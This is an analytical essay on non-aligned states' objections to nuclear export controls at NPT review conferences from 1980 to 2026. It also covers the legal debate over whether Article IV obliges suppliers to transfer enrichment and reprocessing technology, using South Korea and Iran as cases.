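The 1985 conference agreed on a final declaration with 24 paragraphs on Article IV, up from ten in 1975. The parties recognised a "need for more predictable long-term supply assurances", which developing states wanted, and linked it to "effective assurances of non-proliferation", which suppliers wanted. They thought the list of controlled items should keep up with advances in technology. They also urged suppliers to work towards comprehensive safeguards in states outside the treaty, and called for a ban on nuclear transfers to two of those states, Israel and South Africa. Developing states were thus asking for both stricter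 export controls and easier access in the same text.

In 1990 the non-aligned states submitted a draft resolution on peaceful uses. Delegates in the safeguards committee wrote a passage on export controls, which the UN Secretariat quotes, and mentioned the Zangger Committee by name for the first time. They urged all states to adopt its requirements for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. In return, they asked the Zangger Committee to ensure that its requirements "do not hamper the acquisition of such items by States parties" for peaceful uses.

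The request nominally addressed the developing states' concerns, but it would have changed little because the committee's conditions applied to buyers outside the treaty. Delegates did not direct it to the London group, whose guidelines did apply to treaty parties.

In another passage, which had larger effects, the delegates recognised that some goods outside Article III.2 could help a weapons programme and called for "early consultations among States" to coordinate controls on them, without prejudice to Article IV. The Nuclear Suppliers Group cites this recommendation for its dual-use guidelines. Developing states had accepted consultations but received a finished list from a group to which few of them belonged. The UN Secretariat reports that they thought the list did not properly define dual-use items.

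The committee also nearly endorsed comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply, but its members disagreed over one word. According to Stoiber, the draft would have had all suppliers "require" the safeguards, while the Soviet Union, Britain, Belgium, Switzerland and Italy preferred "jointly require". The conference as a whole failed over disarmament, specifically a nuclear test ban and guarantees that nuclear-weapon states would not use their weapons against states without them.

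### Cairo and the extension of 1995

The non-aligned states made their most sweeping objection outside the NPT, at a ministerial meeting in Cairo from 31 May to 3 June 1994. The ministers objected that "ad-hoc export-control groups" were still operating under the pretext of non-proliferation, and said these groups "could impede" economic and social development. They wanted to replace them with universal, non-discriminatory agreements negotiated by all states.

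In 1980 developing states mainly attacked the suppliers' conditions, but at Cairo they objected to the existence of the groups. The ministers also put economic harm first again, which suggests that the 1985 shift towards equality had added an argument without replacing the old one. But they used the cautious phrase "could impede", which describes a risk of harm and not harm that had already occurred.

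In September 1994 Indonesia submitted a paper from the non-aligned and other states to a preparatory meeting for the 1995 conference. These states complained of "unjustified restrictions and constraints" and demanded "free and unimpeded access" to technology for every treaty party with the relevant safeguards agreement. The parties also asked the UN Secretariat to cover export control groups, which its background papers had left out. The resulting paper records another complaint, that suppliers distinguished too little between buyers inside and outside the treaty.

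The non-aligned states had unusual leverage in 1995 because the parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its first 25 years. They used it mostly to press for disarmament. The Acronym Institute's *Reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1998) explains that the nuclear-weapon states accepted a stronger review process to win key non-aligned states' support for indefinite extension. Slow progress on disarmament drove that deal. Two of the three Main Committees discussed export controls, but the deal did not depend on them.

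The parties adopted some language on peaceful uses in the "Principles and Objectives" that accompanied the extension. They agreed that states should fully implement Article IV's undertakings on exchange and give "preferential treatment" to non-nuclear-weapon states party to the treaty. They also recognised comprehensive safeguards as a condition of new supply. In a small change of wording that helped the suppliers, they reaffirmed the right to peaceful nuclear energy in conformity with "articles I, II as well as III", adding the safeguards article to the two that Article IV names. They did not agree on a final declaration reviewing the treaty, largely because last-minute negotiations over the extension took up their time.

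### Why conferences have failed since 2000

The table covers the conferences after 1995. When the parties reached agreement in 2000 and 2010, they mostly repeated earlier positions on exports and peaceful uses.

| Conference | Exports and peaceful uses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Parties reaffirmed comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply and adopted 42 paragraphs on peaceful uses | Final document, including thirteen practical steps on disarmament |
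| 2005 | Iran's secret enrichment work, disclosed in 2002, had raised the question of access to the whole fuel cycle | No final document; no single subject explains the failure |
| 2010 | Parties called on all states to ensure that their exports did not directly or indirectly assist a weapons programme | Final document |
| 2015 | No agreed language | Failed over the Middle East |
| 2022 | No agreed language; Canada and Argentina defended export controls | Failed when Russia objected to wording on Ukraine |
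| 2026 | No agreed language; the last draft had a section on peaceful uses | Failed over Iran, amid wider disputes about disarmament |

In 1999, the chair of the preparatory meeting produced a draft that came closer to the non-aligned position than most agreed texts, but the meeting did not adopt it. The draft reaffirmed the importance of "non-discriminatory and universally binding nuclear control regimes", much as the Cairo ministers had demanded, and also welcomed the suppliers' seminars on export controls.

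On the first day of the 2026 conference, the United States objected to the Non-Aligned Movement's nomination of Iran as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early. Most states praised its paragraphs on wider access to peaceful nuclear energy, the Arms Control Association reported in *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

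Viet then shortened the draft to make agreement easier. The third revision had 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93 in the second (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). By the last day, 22 May, only one paragraph was still in brackets. It expressed concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements and emphasised that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States wanted an explicit reference to Iran's non-compliance, and Iran refused. Viet concluded that the parties could not agree and did not put the text forward for adoption.

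Iran was not the only obstacle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes frustration among non-nuclear-weapon states at late deletions from the draft, which many attributed to lobbying by the nuclear-armed states. By the end, many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer much cared whether the draft passed. It was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed.

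The last draft still had a section on peaceful uses. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the main changes from the first draft. They concern disarmament, Iran, North Korea, the Zaporizhzhia power plant and other subjects, but not export controls. Elbahtimy does not mention export controls among the disputed points either. Whatever the draft contained about them, they do not seem to have divided the conference in its final days.

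Six review conferences have failed outright, in 1980, 1990, 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026. Five failed because of disputes over disarmament, the Middle East, Ukraine or Iran. Export controls did not decide any of these five, though supply rules were a secondary cause in 1980.

Developing states may have cared about enrichment and reprocessing even though they seldom debated them at review conferences. Stoiber observes that views on the two were so far apart that states usually argued about them elsewhere, for instance in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Suppliers could also agree that export controls must not hamper peaceful uses without giving up any of their controls. *Statement by Canada*, which the Canadian government submitted to the 2022 conference, called export controls a "legitimate, necessary, and desirable means" of implementing Article III and added that they should not unduly hinder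 trade under Article IV.

The failures still hurt the developing states' case. Stoiber argues that language adopted by consensus can count as a "subsequent agreement" between the parties, which international law allows as a guide to interpreting a treaty. Governments dispute how far this goes. In 2003 Cuba called parts of the 2000 document binding, while the United States did not consider itself bound by all of it. A committee draft has a much weaker claim to that status. The sentence on unilateral supply conditions and the request not to hamper purchases, two of the most useful texts for the developing states, come from the 1980 and 1990 conferences, which failed mainly over disarmament.

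### What the movement says now

The Non-Aligned Movement's *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019), a working paper for a preparatory meeting, sets out the movement's position in 25 paragraphs. Indonesia's statement to Main Committee III on 4 May 2026 is a shorter, spoken version. The movement also submitted a new working paper on the subject in 2026, so it has not necessarily dropped the points that the speech leaves out.

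Indonesia told the committee that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist, including through "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". The word "undue" implies that some restrictions are proper, so a supplier could accept the sentence while denying that its own are undue. The complaint predates 2026, since SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, quotes almost the same words from an earlier United Nations resolution. "Non inclusive" is a criticism of who may join. In 2019 the movement made this a demand that control arrangements be "transparent and open to participation by all States". "Targeted" implies that the controls single out particular countries, but the statement names none.

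Elsewhere the Non-Aligned Movement is less careful and omits "undue", calling on the conference to "reject any restrictions" on the exchange of goods and information required for peaceful uses. Read literally, those restrictions would include the treaty's own rule that exports must be under safeguards, which the movement supports.

The movement has also changed its legal accusation. In 2019 it described continuing limits on nuclear exports to developing countries as "inconsistent with the provisions of the Treaty" and called for the immediate removal of all restrictions that were. In 2026 it used similar language only for "unilateral, politically motivated restrictions" and for interpretations of the treaty used as a pretext for refusing transfers. In the paragraph that mentions the export control regimes, it expressed concern about them but did not accuse them of breaking the treaty. The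 change since 2019 may only reflect the difference between a speech and a longer paper, but in 2026 the movement rebuked suppliers acting together more mildly than governments acting alone.

The movement has not changed its position on enrichment and reprocessing. The 2026 statement asserts a "sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle for peaceful purposes", which would include both. The 2019 paper defended the same right on the grounds that the treaty requires only safeguards on transfers and prohibits none for their "sensitivity". This directly opposes the suppliers' policy of restraint since 1978 and their 2011 criteria. The movement also insisted in 2026 that comprehensive safeguards are "the universal standard for verification", a standard under which suppliers could not demand an Additional Protocol.

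The paragraph on small modular reactors is new. These are lower-output reactors that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. The movement warns that their development should not "hamper, condition, or redefine" access to nuclear energy or create "implicit expectations or new benchmarks" that put developing countries at a disadvantage. For example, if the main manufacturers sold these reactors only to states with an Additional Protocol, they would create such a benchmark without any change to the guidelines. The movement is trying to prevent conditions on a new technology before they become normal practice.

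The movement also changed its wording on nuclear exports to states outside the treaty. In 2019 it demanded enforcement of a "total and complete prohibition, as stipulated in the Treaty", on nuclear transfers and assistance to all such states. The treaty contains no such prohibition, and Article III.2 allows exports to these states under safeguards. In 2026 the movement limited the demand to states that are outside the treaty "and whose nuclear facilities are not subject to" IAEA safeguards. The new wording is closer to the treaty, but it is unclear how it applies to a state with only some of its facilities under safeguards.

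These texts do not reject export controls altogether. In 2019 the movement said that new nuclear supply to any non-nuclear-weapon state should require comprehensive safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had added the safeguards requirement to its guidelines in 1993. The movement also cited the 2010 conference's call on states to prevent their exports from assisting weapons programmes. The movement can thus support one of the group's main rules while objecting to how the group makes its rules.

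### The statements under the four charges

The table sorts the main statements. Some of them support more than one charge, and each appears where it fits best.

| Charge | 1980 to 1995 | 2019 working paper | 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Suppliers are not honouring rights under Article IV (Group of 77, 1980) | Export limits are inconsistent with the treaty, which makes no exception for sensitive technology | Unilateral restrictions and pretextual interpretations are inconsistent with the treaty |
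| Double standard | Suppliers distinguish too little between parties and non-parties | Non-parties obtain nuclear materials and know-how, in particular from some nuclear-weapon states | The same complaint, with a narrower demand for prohibition |
| Exclusion | Recipients should help write the rules; ad hoc groups should give way to universal agreements | Control arrangements should be open to all states | Export control regimes are "non inclusive" |
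| Deprivation | Controls make it harder to get technology for development | Restrictions widen the gap between developed and developing countries | Restrictions "seriously hamper" the exercise of the right to nuclear energy |

Non-aligned states had made all four charges by 1995 and still make them, though the evidence is uneven. The charges of breach and exclusion rest on the treaty and the suppliers' membership lists, which anyone can check. The movement gives much less evidence of deprivation. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2026 statement names a refused sale, a supplier or a delayed project. Such details may not suit a text that needs the consent of so many governments, but without them the text shows only that members believe they have lost access.

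The charge of a double standard is also in tension with the others. A supplier could answer the charges of breach and deprivation by selling more freely to treaty parties. It could answer the double standard charge equally well by refusing to sell to states outside the treaty, but that would not give developing countries inside it any more reactors.

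## Does Article IV oblige suppliers to supply?

At the 2005 review conference, Cuba called the suppliers' export controls "a violation of the Treaty" and demanded an end to them. In 2009 Iran claimed compensation for the harm the controls had done to its nuclear programme. Both statements appear in the essay collection *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Sokolski, 2010), whose editor disagrees with them.

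The charge that supplier groups breach Article IV combines three claims, and a state can be right about one and wrong about another. The first is that a party is free to develop any peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment and reprocessing, as long as it accepts safeguards. The second is that other states must not obstruct that development. The third, and most demanding, is that exporters must supply what a party in good standing asks for. The first two claims could be true without any exporter being obliged to sell.

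### The rules for reading a treaty

Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, has made the fullest legal case against the suppliers. Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation to the 2000 review conference, reviewed Joyner's 2011 book in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, an article in Arms Control Today. Both accept the rules of interpretation in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Later agreements between the parties about the meaning also count, as does later practice that establishes their agreement. The negotiating record ranks lower, and lawyers use it to confirm a reading or to choose one when the text is ambiguous.

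Much of Article IV is ambiguous, so the record matters. The treaty's purpose is harder to use as a guide because the two sides disagree about what it is. Wulf puts non-proliferation first, citing the treaty's title and the firm wording of Articles I and II, while Joyner gives peaceful uses and disarmament equal weight. Suppliers' practice helps only if recipients have accepted it, because suppliers cannot change what the treaty means through their own conduct alone, however long it continues.

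*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) gives a detailed account of the negotiations. Mohamed Shaker served on the Egyptian delegation in Geneva while governments were drafting the treaty, and later criticised the London guidelines. His account is a useful check because the main replies to Joyner come from former American officials.

### The freedom to develop

Wulf calls the opening of Article IV's first paragraph a savings clause, a common device for leaving existing rights unchanged. Joyner reaches a similar result through the Lotus principle, named after a 1927 court case, which holds that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. In a review published by the Hudson Institute, Christopher Ford, an American lawyer who addressed the 2005 review conference for the United States, considers this the strongest part of Joyner's book. If the right already existed,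 states do not need Article IV's permission to enrich uranium, and the question is whether another article forbids it.

The words "in conformity with Articles I and II" are the main limit on the right. They had a practical use at the time because, as Shaker reports, Brazil twice proposed extending the right to civil nuclear explosives. Ford reads the phrase as a waiver in which states that joined the treaty gave up the unlimited freedom of the Lotus principle and agreed to keep their nuclear activities within those two articles. According to Ford, Joyner denies that the right depends on compliance, which leaves the phrase with almost no effect.

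Ford's argument is stronger on this point, but the waiver covers only what Articles I and II prohibit. In a chapter of Sokolski's collection, Robert Zarate adds that the right must also be exercised in conformity with Article III, which covers safeguards. Few would object, since the Non-Aligned Movement's own 2006 summit described the right as subject to all three articles.

Article II forbids the "manufacture" of nuclear weapons, and the negotiators discussed whether enrichment counts. Shaker reports that in November 1967 Switzerland told the American and Soviet co-chairmen that it did not interpret civil enrichment and plutonium extraction as manufacture. The United States did not want to define the word in full. But William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency, stated for a 1968 Senate hearing that enriching uranium and stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme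 would not violate Article II if both were safeguarded. Goodman adds that American negotiators told other governments the same thing, and considers their statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together.

An earlier Soviet draft would also have banned preparing to manufacture weapons. Spies (2007), in *Iran and the Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, notes that the negotiators rejected this wording, which might have stopped a state earlier. The final treaty therefore leaves a wide range of activities between civil nuclear work and building a bomb unbanned.

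Some of the record supports a stricter view. In February 1966 the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block. Burma's delegate answered a month later that giving up nuclear weapons would in effect mean giving up the production of fissionable material. Ford and Zarate both rely on this remark, but it is weak evidence. One delegate made it more than a year before the superpowers presented their first identical drafts, and the United States later gave the opposite answer.

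The negotiators also rejected wording that would have made the right more explicit. Mexico wanted a right to use nuclear energy "in any manner", and Spain asked for a reference to the entire technology of reactors and fuels. These rejections show that the drafters did not want to name fuel-making as a right, but not that anyone agreed to ban it. In the words of a 2005 American working paper quoted by Ford, the treaty "neither guarantees nor prohibits" acquiring any particular fuel-cycle facility.

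### Could safeguards make the right narrower?

Several American writers have argued that the treaty's safeguards article limits enrichment. In a 2005 newspaper essay, reprinted in the 2010 collection, Sokolski and George Perkovich argue that the treaty does not protect an activity if inspectors cannot detect its misuse in time. They point out that an operator can switch a centrifuge plant from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium overnight. Inspectors also lose track of material at large plants. Japan reported in 2003 that 206 kilograms of plutonium had gone missing over 15 years at a pilot reprocessing plant, and the IAEA considered the loss within permissible limits.

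Zarate turns this into a test with three conditions: the treaty protects fuel-making only if it is economically beneficial, carries a low risk of proliferation and can be effectively safeguarded. The economic condition comes from the treaty's preamble, which promises all parties the "benefits" of peaceful nuclear technology but does not mention access to each technology. Zarate's model is Article V, on peaceful nuclear explosions, which barred non-nuclear-weapon states from having the explosive devices but had nuclear-weapon states provide any benefits from using them. By analogy, suppliers could refuse to sell an enrichment plant and offer a reliable supply of enriched fuel instead.

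Ford reaches a similar position from the history of nuclear controls. The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy classed fissile-material production as intrinsically dangerous, whatever its stated purpose. Ford thinks the drafters of the NPT continued this approach and left decisions about access to case-by-case judgements of risk. But Ford claims only that the narrower reading is "legally available" and superior, not that the treaty compels it. Ford also sees a weakness in the strongest version, which would make technology illegal for non-nuclear-weapon states if inspectors cannot safeguard it effectively. That version would cast doubt on Japan's existing plutonium plants, and a vague text drafted by a committee is more likely to avoid a dispute than to settle it with a ban.

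The analogy with peaceful explosions is weak. Articles I and II expressly cover "other nuclear explosive devices", and Article V provides a substitute for the states that cannot have them. The treaty neither bans enrichment nor provides a substitute for it. Article III obliges a state to accept safeguards on its nuclear material, but does not make its rights depend on how well inspectors do their work. The missing plutonium is a good reason to want fewer such plants, but much weaker evidence that governments gave them up in 1968.

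Governments have not read the treaty this way either. Sokolski concedes that most foreign ministries, including those of the United States and Iran, recognise a right to all peaceful nuclear energy, even reprocessing that loses money. American officials have been less consistent than this suggests. In 2007 the US Energy Department wrote that every NPT party had the right to enrich and reprocess for peaceful purposes. Leading members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called this a mistake and asked for clarification. The State Department replied four months later without answering the question.

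Sokolski returned to the subject in August 2025 with Sharon Squassoni in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*. Goodman cites the article in saying that the treaty creates no explicit right to any specific technology, but concludes that the treaty generally permits enrichment and reprocessing if the state does not use them for weapons. The two positions are compatible because a treaty can permit an activity without guaranteeing a right to it.

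Spies goes further and describes the right to peaceful technology as nearly absolute, which is too strong because the sentence that states the right also sets conditions on it. But the basic freedom is well supported. Most governments distinguish safeguarded enrichment from the weapons the text forbids, and the negotiating record supports that distinction.

### Must other states stand aside?

Goodman notes that some states claim a right to make their own decisions about the fuel cycle and also claim that others are obliged to respect those decisions. The review conferences' language on respecting each country's choices goes back at least to a 1978 session of the UN General Assembly. It is politically useful, but it uses "should" and does not define respect. A government could dislike another country's enrichment plant, refuse to help build it, and still claim to respect the choice.

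The first paragraph of Article IV limits how the treaty may be interpreted, but imposes no duty on other states. The better basis for a duty not to obstruct is the second paragraph, in which all parties "undertake to facilitate" the exchange of technology. A government can hardly facilitate an exchange while working to stop it for no good reason. This duty is easier to meet than a duty to supply, because a government can meet it without handing anything over.

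Joyner makes a slightly different version of this claim against the suppliers in Arms Control Wonk's *Joyner on the NSG* (2011). Joyner argues that several supply conditions, including demands for an Additional Protocol, unlawfully narrowed the right in Article IV's first paragraph and prevented trade that governments should have allowed between private sellers and buyers in developing states. The argument is attractive because it requires a government only to let a willing company sell, not to give anything away.

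But the Lotus principle, on which Joyner relies, also protects the exporting state. That state is free to control exports from its territory unless a rule prohibits it, just as another state is free to enrich. Ford similarly distinguishes a right to do something from a right to other people's help in doing it. To override the exporting state's freedom, Joyner needs to find a duty to supply in Article IV's second paragraph.

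Non-obstruction has more force when a government interferes with someone else's sale. The NSG's consultation rule for dual-use refusals comes close to such interference but leaves the final decision to the other government. Pressure on an unwilling third country would be a clearer case.

Rules outside Article IV also limit non-obstruction. The UN Security Council, for instance, can order sanctions. Goodman points out that the council's powers come from the UN Charter and that the NPT did not reduce them. Iran was expected to argue in 2026 that the Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025 had infringed its Article IV right. The laws of war and the Charter's rules on the use of force are a more natural basis for that complaint.

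### Joyner's case for a duty to supply

Joyner set out the broadest version of the argument in Arms Control Law's *Why Nuclear Supplier States are in Collective Breach of the NPT*, a 2013 post that quotes at length from an earlier book. It runs as follows:

1. The duty to facilitate peaceful nuclear trade is part of what non-nuclear-weapon states received for renouncing weapons.
2. If each supplier can decide for itself whom to help, the exchange becomes one-sided.
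3. Suppliers should therefore provide what a party in good standing asks for.
4. When NSG participants refuse such a party, they breach the treaty.

**Was access a return for renouncing weapons?** The history gives Joyner some support. Shaker explains that the General Assembly had asked for a treaty with an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and discusses peaceful uses under that heading. The August 1967 drafts gave parties a right to take part only in the exchange of information. After proposals from Nigeria and Italy, the final text added the undertaking to facilitate the exchange and extended it to equipment and materials. Introducing this version in May 1968, the US representative called sharing a "commitment to action" by the nuclear powers and others able to contribute.

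Wulf denies that there was any such contract. Non-nuclear-weapon states wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons for their own safety, and the treaty gave them assurances about their neighbours. Before the 1995 conference, a West African official told the Americans that his country was not currently worried about its neighbours' nuclear ambitions but could not know whether that would still be true in 25 years. Ford adds that a clause may have been necessary for agreement and still contain little, since diplomats sometimes accept empty language to give the losing side something to show for the negotiations.

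Wulf is right that both groups gained security, but there could still have been an exchange, because people often receive something extra for doing what is partly in their own interest. Ford's objection is stronger. Even if access was part of the exchange, it could have been promised only loosely, so we have to read the wording of the promise to find out.

In 1969, the US Atomic Energy Commission told the Senate that it did not think Article IV required the United States to meet all requests, and that it expected to keep deciding on cooperation case by case. Joyner, who quotes this statement, objects that it makes the suppliers' duty depend on their own wishes, while inspectors verify the non-nuclear-weapon states' absolute promise not to acquire weapons.

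The negotiating record is evidence against Joyner's argument. It is fair to describe the treaty as an unequal bargain, but that does not prove that the parties agreed to an equal one. According to Shaker, Mexico proposed in September 1967 that states able to do so should have "the duty to contribute". Even Mexico called this an imperfect and general obligation whose practical meaning would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. Canada feared that governments would read it as an unrestricted obligation to comply with every request. Britain thought that some countries would expect to receive for nothing what others had worked hard to produce, and the United States found the proposal too sweeping. The drafters weakened the phrase to "co-operate in contributing".

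States that wanted a firm duty noticed the change. In May 1968, India said that the obligation to contribute was not binding, and South Africa called it hardly adequate. Their statements are especially useful evidence because both states would have gained from the wider reading. Goodman reports that other amendments, which would have created obligations to supply nuclear fuel, also failed. American negotiators made clear that the promise to facilitate would not override existing laws and export controls or compel anyone to provide technology.

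The American government spoke of a commitment to action at the United Nations, where it needed votes for the treaty, but stressed discretion in the Senate, where it needed consent to ratify. If, as Goodman argues, American explanations are authoritative about enrichment, the promise made at the United Nations should count as well. The two positions can just about be reconciled if the commitment is to cooperate in general and the supplier chooses the form of cooperation.

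The 1968 General Assembly resolution commending the treaty also supports Joyner's side. It declared that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials and the equipment to process and produce them. Shaker explains that the sponsors added this to satisfy Italy and others. The wording suggests that governments expected a fairly open market, and it weakens the argument that "production" in Article IV means only generating electricity. But it is a recital in a resolution, it names no supplier, and the treaty has no equivalent sentence.

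Joyner proposes that suppliers should continue transfers at the buyer's request if the buyer belongs to the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and accepts comprehensive safeguards, unless inspectors have produced "positive and objectively demonstrable evidence" of a false declaration or diversion. Joyner would also keep the most widely accepted NSG conditions.

The test would be easier to apply than the NSG's requirement that a supplier be satisfied about the buyer, but it is hard to find in Article IV, which promises the "fullest possible exchange". Ford told the 2005 conference that "possible" acknowledges limits on cooperation, and Zarate notes that the drafters could have written "the fullest exchange". Wulf adds that "facilitate" is much weaker than "shall". Wulf's comparison leaves out the next sentence of Article IV, which says that states in a position to do so "shall also co-operate".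 That sentence requires cooperation in developing peaceful uses further, but it does not entitle a particular buyer to a particular machine.

The word "possible" does not fully settle the question for the suppliers either, because it could refer to technical capacity, cost, security or simply what a government is willing to do. If it meant only willingness, the undertaking would require nothing of suppliers, which would be odd for a phrase that Nigeria and Italy worked to strengthen.

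Article I creates a more serious problem for Joyner's test. Ford argues that nuclear-weapon states need discretion over supply because Article I forbids them to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. A government may have good intelligence about a buyer long before inspectors can prove anything. Iraq, for example, would probably have passed Joyner's test until its secret programme came to light after the 1991 war. Article I does not bind suppliers such as Germany and Japan in the same way, but it would be strange if Article IV required them to make sales that it did not require of the United States.

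**Do refusals by NSG participants breach the treaty?** Wulf relies on later practice. Supplier states attached conditions to nuclear exports before and after the NPT, and the parties knew this when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Joyner's argument is also mainly about nuclear-weapon states, which made up only five of the NSG's 46 participants when Wulf wrote.

This reply works better for some conditions than for others. In 1995 the parties endorsed comprehensive safeguards as a condition of new supply, which is evidence of general agreement. But the non-aligned states have never accepted a special policy of restraint on enrichment and reprocessing, and they dispute any demand for an Additional Protocol. They knew about these practices but protested against them, so their knowledge does not amount to agreement, and practice does not prove that these later conditions are lawful.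 Suppliers may not need such proof, however, because no duty to supply has been found in the text.

Joyner made this charge less firmly in 2011, writing on Arms Control Wonk that the supply conditions were "arguably" a breach of the second paragraph of Article IV. Joyner was more confident that they breached the first paragraph. In 2013, Joyner dropped the qualifier for most refusals to supply enrichment and reprocessing technology.

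There is a reading between Joyner's and the Atomic Energy Commission's. A promise to facilitate could oblige a supplier to consider requests in good faith and to refuse only for reasons connected with the treaty, such as proliferation risk or safety, or for practical reasons such as cost. A refusal meant only to keep a developing country out of a profitable market would then be a breach. None of the main participants in the debate proposes quite this standard, and it would be hard to enforce because governments can always cite security. But it gives "undertake" some legal effect without restoring the duty that Mexico proposed and the negotiators weakened.

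### Who commits the breach

The NSG guidelines are not legally binding, so Joyner is right that they cannot excuse a state from a treaty obligation. But for the same reason, their existence does not normally breach a treaty. A government would commit a breach if it owed a duty to supply and refused a licence, or passed a law requiring its officials to refuse one. Joyner's "collective breach" would therefore be a set of national breaches, each with its own buyer, item and reasons.

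A buyer could still use the guidelines as evidence. If a government rejected an application only because it fell into a restricted category, the buyer could argue that the government had not considered it in good faith. Critics could also argue that agreeing in advance to refuse a whole class of exports is itself a failure to facilitate, even before anyone places an order. That would be the best argument against the group itself, but it would be strongest against an absolute ban, which the 2011 criteria do not impose.

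In 1980, Shaker considered the aims of the London guidelines legitimate and objected less to their content than to a spirit that favoured denying technology to developing countries. Shaker thought that writing the guidelines in secret, without those countries, violated the essence of the cooperation in Article IV. This is a reasonable complaint about how suppliers behaved, but a weak legal claim, because Article IV does not give recipients a role in writing national export rules.

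### South Korea asks for enrichment technology

In 2013 South Korea was negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and wanted it to allow transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the United States was unwilling because of proliferation concerns. Joyner chose this case to test the duty to supply because South Korea was a non-nuclear-weapon state in good standing. The case is favourable to the duty because the United States appears to have objected to transferring the technology, not to have found any fault with South Korea.

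South Korea has a good case that it was free to develop enrichment, because the NPT did not forbid it to build its own plant under safeguards. If it had promised the United States in a separate agreement not to build one, that promise would bind it, but the limit would not come from Article IV. As Goodman notes, the NPT does not stop governments from agreeing on terms for their nuclear cooperation.

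Under Joyner's test, the American refusal breaches the duty to supply. On Goodman's reading it is lawful, because no supplier owes anyone a specific technology. Zarate would ask whether South Korea could get the benefits another way. Foreign companies could enrich uranium for its reactors, but that would not help with its spent fuel. A reader commenting on Joyner's post warned that South Korea would run out of storage space by 2024. Under the good-faith reading, the United States at least had an acceptable kind of reason. Refusing in order to protect American fuel sales would have been harder to defend.

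### Iran after the finding of non-compliance

Iran had broken its inspection agreement. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out nuclear activities without declaring them, and in September 2005 the agency's board formally found Iran in non-compliance. Spies describes an eighteen-year history of reporting violations and secret work.

Suppliers could refuse Iran after 2005 under every reading in this debate, including Joyner's own test, because inspectors had produced evidence that its declarations were incorrect. But such evidence can arrive late. A 2003 article by the analyst Mark Hibbs, reproduced by another reader under Joyner's post, reported that in 1983 the United States stopped the IAEA from helping Iran to produce uranium compounds used in fuel and enrichment. The agency was willing to help and no one had found Iran in breach, so this looks like obstruction. The reader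 argued that such refusals drove Iran to secrecy, but according to Ford, Iran had begun undeclared uranium conversion experiments as early as 1981. A supplier applying Joyner's test in 1983 would therefore have had to assist a state that was already hiding nuclear work.

It is harder to say whether Iran lost its own freedom to enrich. Ford argues that Iran built its programme to be able to make weapons, so the programme did not conform with Article II and Iran could claim no right to it. He leaves open whether a state can recover the right by promising to behave, or must first give up what it gained. Goodman argues more cautiously that safeguarded activities are presumed peaceful, and that a state loses this presumption if it violates its safeguards. Whether the activity is allowed then depends on Articles I, II and III, and Article IV does not permit anything they prohibit.

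Spies sees a problem in proving that a state intends to build weapons. In 2005 an American diplomat listed signs of such an intention, including secret facilities and fuel plants without a clear economic purpose. Spies replies that a state might want such plants for prestige or naval propulsion. Those motives explain building uneconomic plants better than they explain hiding them, but violating safeguards is still a different breach from manufacturing a weapon. The 2005 finding established that Iran had violated safeguards. The United States' conclusion that Iran had also violated Article II required a further judgement about its intentions.

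The Security Council later ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Because obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those in other treaties, Iran was legally bound to comply, whatever right it still had under Article IV.

| Reading | South Korea, 2013 | Iran after 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Joyner: supply any party in good standing | Refusal is a breach | Refusal is lawful |
| Goodman: safeguarded enrichment is generally permitted, but nobody has to supply it | Refusal is lawful; South Korea may develop its own plant | Refusal is lawful; Iran has lost the presumption of peaceful use |
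| Zarate: share the benefits of technology that is hard to safeguard | Refusal is lawful if the benefits are available another way | Refusal is lawful; Iran's enrichment has no protection while it is in breach |
| Good-faith reading of "facilitate" | Lawful if the security concern was genuine | Refusal is lawful |

The freedom to develop is the strongest of the three claims because it needs only the absence of a prohibition, and the negotiators did not prohibit enrichment when asked about it. Non-obstruction has a narrower basis, in the promise to facilitate, and would apply to a state that blocked peaceful trade for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The duty to supply is the weakest because it requires reading "facilitate" as "provide", even though the negotiators weakened Mexico's proposal for a duty to contribute.

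The movement's 2026 wording is therefore legally stronger than its 2019 wording. A general claim that limits on nuclear exports violate the treaty requires something close to a duty to supply. A complaint about "unilateral, politically motivated restrictions" can rest on a duty not to obstruct, though the complaining state would still have to identify a restriction and show that it was politically motivated.

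## The charge of a double standard

Even if Article IV of the NPT obliges nobody to sell, a supplier can act unfairly by refusing a party to the treaty and then selling to a state that never joined. The charge of a double standard can therefore succeed even when the supplier has not breached the treaty. Non-aligned states have made this charge against several different arrangements, and the suppliers have a good answer in some of those cases.

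### What counts as a double standard

To prove a double standard, a critic has to identify the rule, show that two states are alike in the respects that matter to it, and show that they are treated differently for a reason the rule does not allow. If the rule does allow that reason, the result may still be unfair, but the fault lies in the rule and not in how governments apply it.

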